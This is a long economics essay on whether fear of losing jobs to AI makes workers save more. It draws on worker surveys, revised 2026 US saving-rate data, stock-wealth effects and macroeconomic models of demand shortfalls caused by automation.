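Fear of AI went with lower expected saving mainly among workers over 45 who had never used it at work and younger workers who had. Perhaps older workers who use AI have more savings or more confidence in finding another job, while younger ones have seen how it can affect a beginner's tasks. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler warn that some of these groups are small. About 44 worried workers were over 45, and if AI use was as common among them as among worried workers generally, only about 18 had used it at work. The survey year also affected older workers' answers more than AI use did.

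Being able to afford less was the strongest influence on whether workers expected to save less. In 2025, 41% of workers said they could not have afforded the same goods and services as the year before. Of these, 35% expected to save a smaller share of their income, against 11% of the rest. After adjustment, being able to afford less had about twice the effect of worrying about AI. Accounting for affordability also made the effect of worry slightly smaller and less certain. Workers who could afford less and also worried about AI were by far the most likely to expect their saving to fall.

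### The Luxembourg study

In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They surveyed workers in Luxembourg about the risk that AI and other advanced technologies would replace their job or some of its tasks, and compared the answers with contributions to voluntary pension plans. Workers who saw more risk contributed more, and the effect came mainly from people in less stable positions.

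Simply comparing the savings of workers who fear AI with those of workers who don't could mislead, because a careful planner may both read about AI and pay into a pension. Lee and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables. This method relies on a factor that affects how much risk workers see but is otherwise unrelated to their saving, and it uses only the part of their fear that this factor explains. If the factor also affects saving directly, the estimate will be wrong, and no statistical test can fully rule this out.

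Pension savings also make a poor emergency fund, since they are of little use to a clerk who needs to pay her rent next spring. Saving through a pension makes more sense for someone who expects a lasting fall in earnings, because lower earnings usually mean a lower state pension. On that reading, part of what Lee and colleagues measured is expected-loss saving. Tax relief on pension contributions may also have attracted money that workers would otherwise have kept in the bank.

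The concentration among people in unstable jobs may be because they have the most to fear from new technology. It may also be because they lack a good employer pension, as many American business owners do, and have to arrange their own. In that case, fear of AI would have prompted them to do something they already needed to do.

### Whether the two results conflict

The same person could give the answers that both studies recorded. Suppose the clerk now spends $54,000 of her $60,000 pay and saves the other 10%. She hears that her employer plans to use AI to settle claims and thinks there is a 30% chance that she will lose her job halfway through next year and then receive benefits of half her pay. She decides to spend only $51,000 next year. If she keeps her job, she will save $9,000, or 15% of her income. If she loses it, she will receive $45,000 and draw $6,000 from her savings. Her expected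 saving is therefore $4,500 on an expected income of $55,500, or about 8%. She is cutting her spending by $3,000 because of AI, yet she could truthfully tell the Boston researchers that she expects to save a smaller share of her income next year.

Respondents compared next year with this year, which may also explain the result. A worker who had already built up a reserve in 2025 would expect to save less in 2026 even if her reserve stayed large. The buffer-stock model predicts this pattern after a single jump in risk. Adjusting for whether people had saved less in the survey year does not rule out this explanation.

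The Boston researchers also defined saving as income that people neither spend nor invest. A worker who moves $200 a month from her bank account to a pension fund saves less under that definition but more under the Luxembourg one. Respondents only said whether they expected their saving share to fall, so the survey doesn't show how many expected it to rise. Fear of AI might push some workers to save more and others to save less, and the survey would detect only the second group.

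Because of these differences, the two studies do not contradict each other, but they also do not settle whether AI makes people build up reserves. Many of the worried workers in the Boston survey may have been too short of money to prepare. The effect of affordability supports this explanation, as do the Danish bank records, where only people who already had a cushion added to it.

The survey recorded only whether these workers were worried, not how soon they expected to lose their jobs or how likely they thought it was. A 35-year-old who thinks AI may replace her in 2032 and a 55-year-old whose department closes in March would both count as worried, though the first has good reason to save and the second will soon have to spend savings. The large effect among workers over 45 could mean that more of them expect to lose their jobs soon, or that some plan to retire early and live on what they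 have.

### Retraining and advice from AI

Some workers respond to the threat by preparing for different work. In a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries by researchers from Oxford and Zurich, 30% feared losing their job to technology, according to the University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain*. Those who felt most at risk were more willing to retrain. Workers who say they are willing may not go on to train, but for those who do, the cost of training could also explain a little of the Boston result.

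Others may ask an AI system what to do. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) had a representative sample of people write their own requests for guidance on spending and investing, put them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen if people followed the answers for life. In the simulations, they held larger savings buffers than they do now. Blumberg (2026) summarises the findings in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, writing that the advice generally pushes people to spend less and save more, though it leads to less wealth for women and for people who know less about finance. People who followed the advice in the simulations also let their spending change too much when they lost a job or their income changed, even though they had plenty of money in the bank.

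If millions of worried workers take such advice, saving could rise more than it would from their own caution alone. The simulations do not show how many would follow the advice.

### Evidence that could settle the question

A convincing study would follow the same workers for several years and link their answers to bank, pension and debt records. Researchers would ask each worker how likely she is to lose her job to AI within one year and within five, and how much she would expect to earn afterwards. They would then check whether her spending and balances changed after her answers did. The pension and debt records would show whether she had saved more overall or only moved money between accounts. Asking about the size of the loss as well as its probability would let researchers separate precautionary saving from saving to cover the expected loss, as Hartmann and Leth-Petersen did for ordinary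 unemployment.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether people who fear losing their jobs to AI save more. *Does artificial intelligence improve or reduce the level of regional savings?* uses data on Chinese cities from 2008 to 2020 and reports that saving rises with AI use up to a point and then falls. But cities differ in many ways besides their use of AI, and the data do not show whether the people who felt threatened were the ones who saved.

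A better test is most likely to come from Denmark. In *Worker Preparedness Across the Marshallian Runs*, Caplin, Leth-Petersen and colleagues (2025) present survey questions about how prepared workers are for disruption in the short, medium and long run, including their plans for finding another job and for retraining. Researchers can link the answers to the Danish registers, and a panel in Copenhagen has already provided some early evidence. The Danish interviews about the odds of losing a job ended in 2016, so researchers would have to ask the new questions for a few years before they could see how people's saving changes with their views of AI.

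A randomised experiment like the one on economic growth would give a clearer answer about cause, but it may be hard to change what people believe about AI. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, American adults read about the rapid progress of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. They then predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but their economic outlook and views on policy hardly changed. If a message raised workers' stated odds of losing their job by two percentage points, the Danish estimate implies that someone on the clerk's salary would save about $70 more. Savings vary so much from person to person that an experiment would need a very large sample to detect that difference. A large layoff at a well-known insurer might change more minds than a message would, and researchers already interviewing its competitors' staff could see what those workers did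 next.

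## What national saving and spending data show

Nobody has yet used bank records to track workers who fear AI, but any extra saving they do is also counted in the national accounts. The US personal saving rate is the share of after-tax income that households have left after spending and interest on their debts. It was above 10% for much of the 1970s, fell to about 3% by 2007 and rose to about 6% in 2009, during the Great Recession. Fear of losing work is only one possible cause of such swings, so economists have to separate its effect from those of other causes.

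### How economists separate precaution from other causes

In *Dissecting Saving Dynamics*, Carroll, Slacalek and Sommer treat the whole country as one buffer-stock household whose target wealth depends on expected unemployment and on how easy it is to borrow. They take wealth from the Federal Reserve's household balance sheets. They measure ease of borrowing by adding up, over time, banks' quarterly survey answers about whether they have become more willing to make consumer loans. They measure expected unemployment with a University of Michigan survey that asks people whether they expect unemployment to rise.

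The simplest version of their method is an equation,

saving rate = a − b × wealth − c × credit + d × expected unemployment,

with coefficients estimated from several decades of data. Multiplying d by the rise in expected unemployment between two dates gives the part of the change in saving that goes with fear of unemployment. The same calculation works for wealth and credit.

Easier credit explained the long decline in saving before 2007. Wealth and expected unemployment explained much of the movement around that trend, including the jump in saving during the Great Recession. The relative contribution of each factor is least certain for the recession itself, because share and house prices collapsed, banks stopped lending and people began to fear for their jobs at about the same time. The estimates for that period therefore rely on earlier episodes such as the stock market crash of 1987,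 when share prices fell but unemployment did not rise.

*Precautionary Savings in the Great Recession* (2012), by Ashoka Mody, Franziska Ohnsorge and Damiano Sandri, compares advanced economies. It finds that households saved more when labour income was more uncertain, even after allowing for wealth, credit, government budgets, population age and global financial stress. The paper attributes at least two-fifths of the rise in saving rates between 2007 and 2009 to precaution. If that share held in the United States, precaution added a little over one percentage point to the saving rate. Some of this was probably saving for expected income losses rather than for uncertainty.

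A one-point change is a useful benchmark for judging AI's effects, since it took a recession in which American unemployment doubled to 10%. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026.

### A low saving rate, revised upwards

Horwich (2026) wrote in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a 3 August article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that Americans were "showing no evidence of precautionary saving". He noted that the saving rate had generally fallen since AI caught the public's attention and was near historic lows. That was a fair reading of the figures he had. In the St. Louis Fed's *Personal Saving Rate* series, as it stood on 30 July, the rate fell every month from 3.8% in February to 2.7% in June.

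The figures changed eight weeks later, on 30 September, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles them, published its annual update. The update opened the accounts to revision back to the start of 2021, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*. BEA (2026) had announced in August that it would add tax records, a large Census survey of businesses and other data that arrive too late for the monthly estimates.

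| Month of 2026 | Saving rate as published by 30 July | Saving rate as published from 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| April | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| May | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| June | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| July | not yet published | 4.6% |
| August | not yet published | 4.1% |
| September | not yet published | 3.8% |
| October | not yet published | 4.1% |

The steep drop during the spring has disappeared. The latest figure, for October, amounts to about $1 trillion of saving at an annual rate (BEA, *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026*, 2026).

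The revisions can be this large because saving is the small difference between income and spending, which are both very large. Households have about $24 trillion a year after tax and spend all but about $1 trillion of it. For June's rate to go from 2.7% to 4.4%, income had to rise by only about 1.8% relative to spending. The additional saving probably came from income that the first estimates had missed, because BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) also revised second-quarter spending growth upward. By the measure above, June's revision alone was larger than the precautionary saving of the Great Recession.

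Horwich's claim that saving had been falling since AI became prominent also depends on the starting date. In BEA's *March 2026 Personal Income and Outlays* (2026), which predates the revision, the saving rate was 3.6% in March 2026, compared with 3.4% in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. It rose and then fell between those dates. The Federal Reserve's separate measure, which counts purchases of long-lasting goods such as cars as saving, is much higher. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Personal Sector; Personal Saving* series, it rose from 7.5% of after-tax income in 2022 to 11.9% in 2024, then fell to 9.5% in 2025. Neither pattern is much use as evidence about AI, since saving was unusually low in 2022, partly because households were spending money they had saved during the pandemic.

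The revision weakens the claim of a historic low, although a saving rate of 4.1% is still low by the standards of the past sixty years. The revised data show no surge in precautionary saving, as the rate has fallen slightly since July.

### Why saving stayed low while fear rose

Evidence from earlier decades suggests that Americans should have felt pressure to save more in 2026. PYMNTS's *Weaker Job Prospects Put Consumers’ Cash Cushions in Focus* (2026) reports a survey in which Americans put the chance of higher unemployment in a year at 44.4%, the highest since April 2020. They put their chance of finding a new job if they lost theirs at only 45.4%. But they were fairly confident of keeping their current jobs, which may have limited the effect on their saving.

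In Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn noted that consumption had grown at an annual rate of 6.6% in August while consumer confidence was very low, and he doubted that surveys of mood are much of a guide to what people buy. After inflation, spending was then flat in September and October.

Part of the explanation is that prices have risen faster than pay. Prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, and after-tax income fell 0.3% in September after inflation, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, September 2026* (2026). A family that keeps buying the same groceries when its real income falls saves less, whatever it thinks about AI. Marketplace's *GDP is up 3.4%, but the savings rate is down* (2026) similarly reported that much of the summer's increase in spending only kept pace with inflation. This is consistent with the Boston Fed's worker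 survey, in which being able to afford less was the strongest influence on expected saving.

The other part is the stock market. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and late July 2026, the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 80%, led by technology shares associated with AI. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that people spend about 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth. He estimated that this extra spending totals roughly 0.5% to 1% of GDP a year.

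This kind of spending lowers the saving rate because the BEA does not count capital gains as income. Someone who sells shares at a $10,000 profit and spends the profit on a kitchen adds $10,000 to national spending and nothing to national income. Any tax she pays on the profit lowers her recorded after-tax income. After-tax income is about three-quarters of GDP, so McKay's estimate implies that stock gains have lowered the saving rate by about 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. Without them, October's rate would have been about 5% instead of 4.1%.

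### How much of the spending comes from shares

The best-known estimate for a single year comes from Sixtine Bigot and Aurélien Espic of the Banque de France. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (2026) examines why American consumption held up so well in 2025 despite inflation and uncertainty. According to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Bigot and Espic attribute about half of that year's 2% growth in consumption to the rise in stock wealth, with each added dollar of wealth raising consumption by 2.7 cents. They relied on Federal Reserve research that estimates this response separately for different income groups, according to Econbrowser's *How Much Is the Stock Market Boom Fueling Consumption?*

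The effect is half of 2%, or 1% of American consumption, which is roughly $210 billion. At 2.7 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, stock wealth would have had to rise by nearly $8 trillion during the year, which is plausible for a market of this size. But one year's gains would then have added about 0.7% of GDP to spending, which is in the middle of the range that McKay gave for nearly four years of gains. Both estimates use almost the same number of cents per dollar, so they must be counting different amounts of wealth. McKay called his figure a ballpark, and it may be too low.

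How much consumption rises per dollar of gains is also uncertain. In *Fortune*, Ma (2025) reported an estimate of 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. Applied to the same gains, 5 cents would explain nearly all the growth in consumption in 2025, leaving little for rising wages or population to explain. The lower figure therefore seems more believable.

Rising share prices lift growth only while they keep rising. If prices level off, people can go on spending at the higher level, but the boost to growth ends. If prices fall, the saving rate should rise, which could easily be mistaken for a response to fear of AI. Chinn considered a loss of $3 trillion in stock market value. If each dollar lost reduced spending by 2.7 cents, spending would fall by about $80 billion and the saving rate would rise by about a third of a percentage point. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*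 (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) examined falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 and projected substantial declines in consumption. Chinn added that a disorderly fall would also make people more uncertain. Precaution and lost wealth would then both raise saving, as they did in 2008.

### A low total can hide worried savers

The richest tenth of American households hold almost 90% of household-owned stocks and mutual funds, according to Horwich, and do a disproportionate share of the spending. The national saving rate weights people by income, so these households' choices can easily outweigh those of office workers.

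If workers with a tenth of all income followed the claims clerk's five-year plan, they would raise the national saving rate by a third of a point, the same increase that Chinn's $3 trillion fall in share prices would cause. McKay estimates that stock gains have lowered the rate by two to four times as much. Together, these effects would lower the national rate even though every one of the worried workers was building a reserve.

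Both forces can act on the same person. If the clerk's retirement account has gained $20,000 since 2022, she might spend an extra $540 a year, at 2.7 cents per dollar, while trying to save an extra $2,000 because of AI. In the buffer-stock model, the gain also brings her closer to her target, so she needs to save less. Part of what economists count as the effect of stock wealth on spending is therefore a reduced need for precautionary saving.

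Some groups have neither shares nor spare income. Cristina Arellano, also of the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that AI-inspired spending was "not for every segment", and especially not for young people leaving college. Graduates who cannot find a first job also lower the saving rate, because they spend without earning.

### Europe saves more, but not clearly because of AI

Households in the euro area saved roughly 15% of their disposable income in 2025, compared with 12% to 13% before the pandemic. European and American statisticians define saving differently, so the change over time is more informative than the difference in levels. Europeans hold less of their wealth in shares than Americans do, which is one reason Bigot and Espic give for the difference in consumption. Because the stock market has a smaller effect on saving in Europe, precautionary saving ought to be easier to see there.

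The timing does not support an explanation based on AI, however. European saving rose between 2020 and 2023 in every country and for most kinds of household, and much of that period came before ChatGPT's release. Economists at the bank BNP Paribas attribute part of the increase to which households received more income. Pensions rose with inflation, and pensioners save more than the average European. Higher income from property in 2022 and 2023 went mostly to the wealthiest households, who spend less of each extra euro. Retirees have no jobs to lose to AI, so their saving is not evidence about automation. Arellano noticed more pessimism about the economy in Europe than in America, and some of Europe's saving may well be precautionary, but other worries, including war and energy prices, could account for that.

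### Why the Chinese city study is weak evidence

*Does artificial intelligence improve or reduce the level of regional savings?* is one of the few attempts to link AI directly to saving totals. The preprint controls for lasting differences between cities, such as Shanghai's wealth, and for anything that affected all cities in the same year, but not for changes that happened faster in some cities than in others. Cities that adopted AI quickly probably also had faster-rising house prices and more young migrants, and both affect saving.

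The preprint's main result, that saving rises with AI and then falls, has several possible explanations. Fear of redundancy might drive the rise, and online shopping and easier credit might drive the fall. The preprint also finds that AI promotes the digital economy, and that saving rises and then falls as the digital economy grows. In the largest cities, saving starts to fall at a lower level of AI, which also has more than one possible explanation. The data end in 2020, when few office workers had seen software write text.

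### The data that would show precaution

Each possible cause should change the saving of different people.

| Cause | Whose saving would change | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Employees in exposed occupations who have some spare income, probably those under 45 most of all | Bank deposits rise while pay is still normal |
| Stock gains | The richest tenth, including retired people | Saving recovers when share prices fall |
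| Prices rising faster than pay | Households with little spare income, in every occupation | Credit card balances grow |
| Job losses that have already happened | Displaced workers and new graduates without work | Deposits shrink |

Researchers would therefore need saving data broken down by income, age and the AI exposure of a person's occupation, for several years before and after 2022. They could then repeat the comparison that He and colleagues made in China, with lightly exposed workers in place of government employees. Retired people would serve as a check. If their saving rose as much as that of exposed workers, something other than fear of losing a job would have to be the cause.

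Workers exposed to AI are often well paid and own shares, so a rising stock market may lower their saving while fear of AI raises it. A fair comparison has to match people with similar portfolios and separate employees from business owners, whose inclusion distorted older American estimates of precautionary saving.

The Survey of Consumer Finances covers wealth thoroughly, but it runs only every three years, and its public files group occupations too broadly to single out claims clerks. Banks see deposits and card spending every day, and many can identify a customer's employer, though not always the customer's job. Linking bank records to job titles would be worthwhile because an extra $2,000 a year in saving is easy to see in one clerk's account, even though the total effect of millions of clerks doing the same could be smaller than the next revision to the national figures.

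## When more saving lowers total spending and employment

If the claims clerk spends $2,000 less this year, the shops, restaurants and builders she would have paid earn $2,000 less. When many people cut back at once, those businesses may hire fewer workers, which gives the clerk more reason to worry about her own job. Economists have built this loop into models of whole economies and estimated how much it deepened past recessions. Two models published in 2026 show how AI could cause a slump, but neither includes workers' fear of losing their jobs.

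### How caution turns into unemployment

If prices, wages and interest rates all adjusted at once, investment would rise as consumption fell. But firms are slow to change prices and wages. A restaurant that loses a tenth of its customers usually keeps its menu prices, buys less food and does not replace a waiter who leaves.

Ravn and Sterk (2012), in *Job Uncertainty and Deep Recessions*, modelled an economy in which workers cannot buy insurance against unemployment, firms find it costly to change prices, and real wages do not fall. The loop has four steps:

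1. Layoffs rise, or laid-off people take longer to find work. Workers who still have jobs become more worried and spend less.
2. Firms sell less. They cut output because they change prices only slowly.
3. With less to produce, firms advertise fewer vacancies.
4. Finding a new job takes longer still, so losing one would cost more. Employed workers save even more, and the loop starts again.

Ravn and Sterk fed the rise in American layoffs after 2007, and the growing difficulty of finding work, into the model. Unemployment rose from 4.7% in July 2007 to 10% in October 2009, while vacancies fell by about half. The model reproduced both changes closely but understated long-term unemployment. The share of unemployed people who had been out of work for six months or more passed 40% in reality but stayed just under 30% in the model.

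They then repeated the exercise with prices that adjust freely, and again with families that fully insure their members. Unemployment rose far less in both cases. The insured families expected the same average loss of income as everyone else but hardly changed their spending, which suggests that precaution caused most of the fall in spending in the original exercise. The loop also created much of the uncertainty that workers were responding to. By early 2009, uncertainty about income had risen almost twice as much in the original exercise as it did with flexible prices.

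The loop depends on hiring as well as layoffs, so it could start in a labor market with little hiring and few layoffs, like that of 2026. Ravn and Sterk found that workers' saving responded mainly to the risk of losing a job and immediately being among those who struggle to find another. A clerk whose skills software has replaced could be in that group as soon as she loses her job.

### How much the loop has mattered

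In Ravn and Sterk's model, no household can build up savings, so saving cannot fund investment. In *Precautionary saving and aggregate demand*, Challe, Matheron and colleagues (2017) used a model in which precautionary saving reduces employment by lowering consumption but supports investment by lowering interest rates. They estimated the model on American data, identified the shocks that hit the economy in three recessions, and simulated the same shocks in a version where workers have full insurance.

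Consumption fell by 3.5% in the Great Recession, and would have fallen by about 2% without the precautionary motive. A worker's chance of losing her job in a given quarter rose from 4% to 6%, and about half of that rise came from the feedback between precautionary saving and unemployment. Investment fell by roughly as much as it would have without the precautionary motive, because lower interest rates offset the effect of weaker sales. In the 1990–91 recession, the feedback was weaker but still turned moderate growth in consumption into stagnation. In the short, mild recession of 2001, precautionary saving steadied the economy slightly.

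The gap between 3.5% and 2% reflects more than precaution, because the fully insured workers in the comparison also borrow more and react differently to an extra dollar. Interest rates were also close to zero during part of the Great Recession, which limited the central bank's response. But the model covers only unemployment risk, and Challe and colleagues expect that adding wage risk, which AI may also increase, would strengthen the precautionary motive.

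The effect on investment depends on where people put their savings. In *Unemployment (Fears) and Deflationary Spirals*, Den Haan, Rendahl and Riegler (2018) found that a lack of insurance and slow-moving wages each dampen business cycles on their own but magnify them together. If wages are flexible, some of the extra saving goes into company shares and supports hiring. But people who fear losing their jobs also want to hold more cash, which pushes prices down. If wages do not fall too, labour becomes more expensive relative to what firms earn from sales. Profits fall, shares become less attractive, and firms create fewer jobs.

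Bayer, Luetticke and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Precautionary Savings, Illiquid Assets, and the Aggregate Consequences of Shocks* by separating money that people can easily spend from wealth tied up in physical capital. When incomes become riskier, households hold more spendable money and invest less in physical capital, so consumption and investment fall together. The clerk, for example, would probably put money in a savings account instead of extending her house.

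### A scale for AI

Suppose AI frightens households that account for 40% of consumption into spending 3% less. Consumption is about 68% of American GDP, so demand falls by

0.40 × 0.03 × 0.68 = 0.8% of GDP,

or about $260 billion a year, before anyone responds. By a common rule of thumb, each 1% of lost output adds about half a percentage point to unemployment, which would therefore rise from 4.0% to about 4.4%.

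The assumed 3% cut is small for each household, about $1,600 a year for the clerk, who spends $54,000. But it is a large assumption that households accounting for 40% of consumption would be frightened enough to make it. In the Boston Fed survey, only about 10% of workers feared losing their own job to AI. If households with a tenth of consumption cut back by 3%, demand would fall by only 0.2% of GDP. Actual layoffs would have to be very large to reduce demand as much as the 40% scenario does. If households spend a fifth less after losing their jobs, those accounting for 6% of all consumption would have to lose theirs.

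The feedback between saving, spending and employment could then make the fall in consumption larger. In the Great Recession, it made the fall about 1.75 times as large. At that rate, a fall of 0.8% of GDP would become 1.4%. In conditions like those of 2001, the feedback would add nothing.

A gradual rise in income risk is easier to manage. If risk rose over five years and the same households built up their reserves at the slow pace in Carroll's simulations, demand would be about 0.5% of GDP lower by the fifth year. This would reduce spending growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point each year, which a central bank could normally offset.

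### Why risk has to rise in a slump

The loop continues only if a weaker economy makes individual incomes riskier, which does not always happen. Suppose the clerk has a 5% chance of losing her job and living on benefits of $30,000. Her income risk, measured as in the Danish study, is about $6,500. If a slump raises her chance of losing the job to 8%, her income risk rises to about $8,100. If her employer instead avoids layoffs by cutting everyone's pay by 10%, it falls to about $5,200, because she has less to lose. Her average income is lower in both cases, but only the higher chance of a layoff gives her more reason to save as a precaution.

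The exponential utility that Caballero used gives a formula for this:

spending today = expected spending next year − an interest-rate term − (γ/2) × variance of next year's spending,

where γ measures risk aversion. If the variance never changes, people who expect to spend $100 less next year spend $100 less today. If the variance rises in a slump, they cut today's spending by more than $100, and if it falls, by less.

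Iván Werning showed in *Incomplete Markets and Aggregate Demand* (2015) that total spending in an economy of uninsured people can behave as if it came from one fully insured household, provided that individual incomes rise and fall in step with national income. Spending becomes more volatile if risk rises in bad times. Sushant Acharya and Keshav Dogra (2020) confirmed this in a model where everyone has the same marginal propensity to consume, so the extra volatility does not depend on slumps taking money from the people most likely to spend it. Risk that the slump itself increases drives Ravn and Sterk's loop, and they call it "endogenous countercyclical income risk".

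With AI, the threat to jobs comes from technology, which may advance fastest in a boom. If the clerk worries only about what the software can do, weak sales elsewhere do not add to her fear, and the fall in demand stops near the initial 0.8%. But if companies delay automation layoffs until downturns, as Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects, a weak economy will bring those layoffs closer and strengthen the loop between job fears and weak demand.

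### A slump caused by shifting income

In the model in Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), AI shifts income toward people who save more of it. Workers are 90% of the population and spend everything they earn. The other 10% own the capital and save much of their income, partly because they like being wealthy. AI raises the share of tasks that machines perform from 40% to 43%, with half of the remaining increase occurring each year. The owners' share of income rises by the same amount.

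Suppose output is initially $100, of which workers earn and spend $60. The owners' consumption and firms' investment make up the other $40, and stay at $40 as long as the real interest rate does not change. Once the owners receive 43 cents of each dollar, output can settle only where 43% of it equals $40, which is about $93. These are the long-run results with their parameter values:

| | Before AI | After AI, interest rate unchanged | After AI, full employment |
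|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income and spending | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income, including what pays for investment | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Real return on capital | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

AI raises the economy's productive capacity by 10%, but output falls by 7% because people spend too little. Each firm automates to cut its costs and raise its sales, but when all firms automate, sales fall. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict this outcome, and they call their parameter values highly speculative. The middle column also assumes that the central bank leaves interest rates unchanged while an eighth of employment disappears, which no modern central bank would choose to do.

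A central bank that does aim for full employment faces two difficulties in the model, the first of which is inflation. In the first year, the workers' share of income falls from 60% to 58.5%, but output rises by only about 0.3% because firms have not yet built the capital they need. Real wages therefore have to fall by about 2% to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut dollar wages, so prices have to rise instead. Productivity growth, high inflation and a weak labour market could then appear together, an unusual combination.

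The second difficulty comes later. The natural rate of interest rises at first, as firms invest in automation, and then falls below its starting point because workers have a smaller share of income to spend. In a version of the model where the safe real interest rate starts at 0.5% and cannot go below zero, the central bank eventually cannot cut rates any further, and unemployment and weak investment persist. This result depends heavily on the assumed floor. With 2% inflation, a central bank can bring the real rate down to −2% by cutting its own rate to zero, and the natural rate in this example falls only slightly below zero. A lasting slump would require a larger fall in demand, or inflation that had already dropped.

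Fornaro and Wolf suggest an employment subsidy, paid to firms in proportion to their wage bill and financed by a tax on the owners. A cut in labour taxes would work the same way. Based on their equations, a 5% subsidy would restore the workers' share to 60%. It would also lower labour costs, and so prices, during the inflationary phase. The subsidy would cost 3% of GDP, or nearly $1 trillion a year in the United States. At full employment, it also reduces investment, because workers' extra spending leads the central bank to raise interest rates.

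Fornaro and Wolf assume that workers spend their whole pay every year and that, once AI arrives, everyone knows exactly how automation will unfold. Workers in their model therefore do no precautionary or expected-loss saving, and the slump comes entirely from income moving to people who spend less of it.

### Firms that lose one another's customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that firms would go on automating even if they could see that it was destroying their own market, because each firm keeps all of the cost savings from a layoff but bears only a small part of the resulting loss in sales.

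Suppose seven competing firms each employ clerks at $60,000, and AI can do a clerk's work for $18,000. A firm that replaces one clerk saves $42,000. The clerk recovers 30% of her lost pay through a new job or benefits, so her income falls by $42,000. She used to spend half of her income on what the seven firms sell, so they lose $21,000 in sales, including $3,000 at her former employer. The employer gains $39,000 from the layoff, but the seven firms together gain only $21,000.

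Each additional task is harder to hand over to AI, so firms stop before they automate everything. If the cost of integrating AI rises steadily, to $60,000 for the last task, each firm automates 65% of its tasks. The seven firms would earn the most if they all stopped at 35%, where automation would raise profit by about $3,700 per job, compared with about $1,000 at 65%. Workers would also be better off at 35%. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each firm gains by automating more, whatever the others do. More competitors make the problem worse, since each bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

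Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose. In this example, the tax is $18,000 a year, six-sevenths of the $21,000 in total lost sales. It reduces each firm's gain from a layoff to $21,000, the same as the group's gain. A tax on profits would not have this effect, because it takes the same percentage of profit whether or not the firm automates. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers then found better jobs, the tax could fall over time.

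The size of the problem depends on how much income displaced workers recover. Davis and von Wachter found an average loss of 12%, which implies that displaced men recovered 88%. At that rate, each layoff costs the seven firms only $3,600 in sales. They would automate 69% of their tasks when 64% would be best, and the right tax would be about $3,100. Losses are larger in the first years after a layoff, and AI may cause larger losses than past displacement did, but a tax near $18,000 would be justified only if displacement were much more damaging than it has been.

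The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the sector's products and that the $18,000 paid for AI leaves the sector. In an extension where owners spend some of their profits on those products, total sales stop falling once owners spend half of the $42,000 that firms save, ignoring integration costs.

This model contains no precautionary saving either. It covers a single period, so there is no future to save for, and workers spend a fixed share of whatever they earn.

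### What precaution would add

In both models, workers cut spending only after their pay falls. With precautionary saving, spending could fall before anyone lost a job, because people would react to announcements, news about AI and what they saw at other firms. The demand arithmetic above describes such a case, since the worried households are still on full pay.

Precautionary saving would also increase the harm each layoff does to other firms. Suppose the seven firms replace one clerk in ten, and the other nine respond by cutting their spending by 3%, or about $1,600 each. Half of that money would have gone to the seven firms, so they lose a further $7,300 of sales per layoff. Their total loss rises from $21,000 to about $28,000, and the tax that corrects for it rises from $18,000 to about $24,000.

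Savings would make the later part of a slump milder, however. A clerk who has saved an extra $10,000 can spend it when her pay falls, whereas a worker in Fornaro and Wolf's model has to cut her spending immediately by the full amount of the lost pay. Precautionary saving would therefore make some of the fall in demand happen earlier. If AI then eliminated fewer jobs than people had feared, that early fall would have been unnecessary.

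Early precautionary saving would also change the central bank's task. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the natural interest rate rises in the first years because firms are investing heavily. Workers who fear losing income would save more during those same years, so the rate might rise less or not at all.

### What could prevent a slump

**Lower interest rates.** In Ravn and Sterk's model, the central bank normally changes its rate by 1.5 points for each point by which inflation misses its target, but much of the loop's effect disappears if it responds by about 2 points. The cuts may have to be large. Suppose people who lose their jobs spend a fifth less, and the chance of becoming unemployed in a given quarter rises by two percentage points, about as much as Challe and colleagues report for the Great Recession. In Ravn and Sterk's spending equation, the annual real interest rate would have to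 fall by about 3 percentage points to stop employed workers from cutting back. That is probably an overestimate, because workers in the model cannot build up savings, which would make them less worried about losing their jobs.

Rate cuts fail when rates are already near zero, and they are hard to justify when inflation is high, as it was in 2026. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, describes a case in which the cost of adopting AI pushes up prices while optimism about AI inflates the stock market. Raising rates could then set off a financial crisis, and lowering them could add to inflation. The central bank may also recognise the problem late, since the first saving figures are unreliable.

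**Investment in AI.** Companies that build data centres want to borrow while workers worried about AI want to save. If savings like the clerk's reach these companies, the resulting construction and equipment orders can replace some of the lost consumption. Lenzu reports that by late 2025 these companies were shifting quickly from their own cash to borrowing, through bonds, private loans and other channels.

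AI investment stops offsetting the drop in consumer spending when the building boom ends, as it does in Fornaro and Wolf's model, or when lenders lose confidence in AI. It also offsets less of the drop if savers keep their money in bank deposits and banks can't or won't lend it. Meanwhile, weak sales can discourage investment in the rest of the economy.

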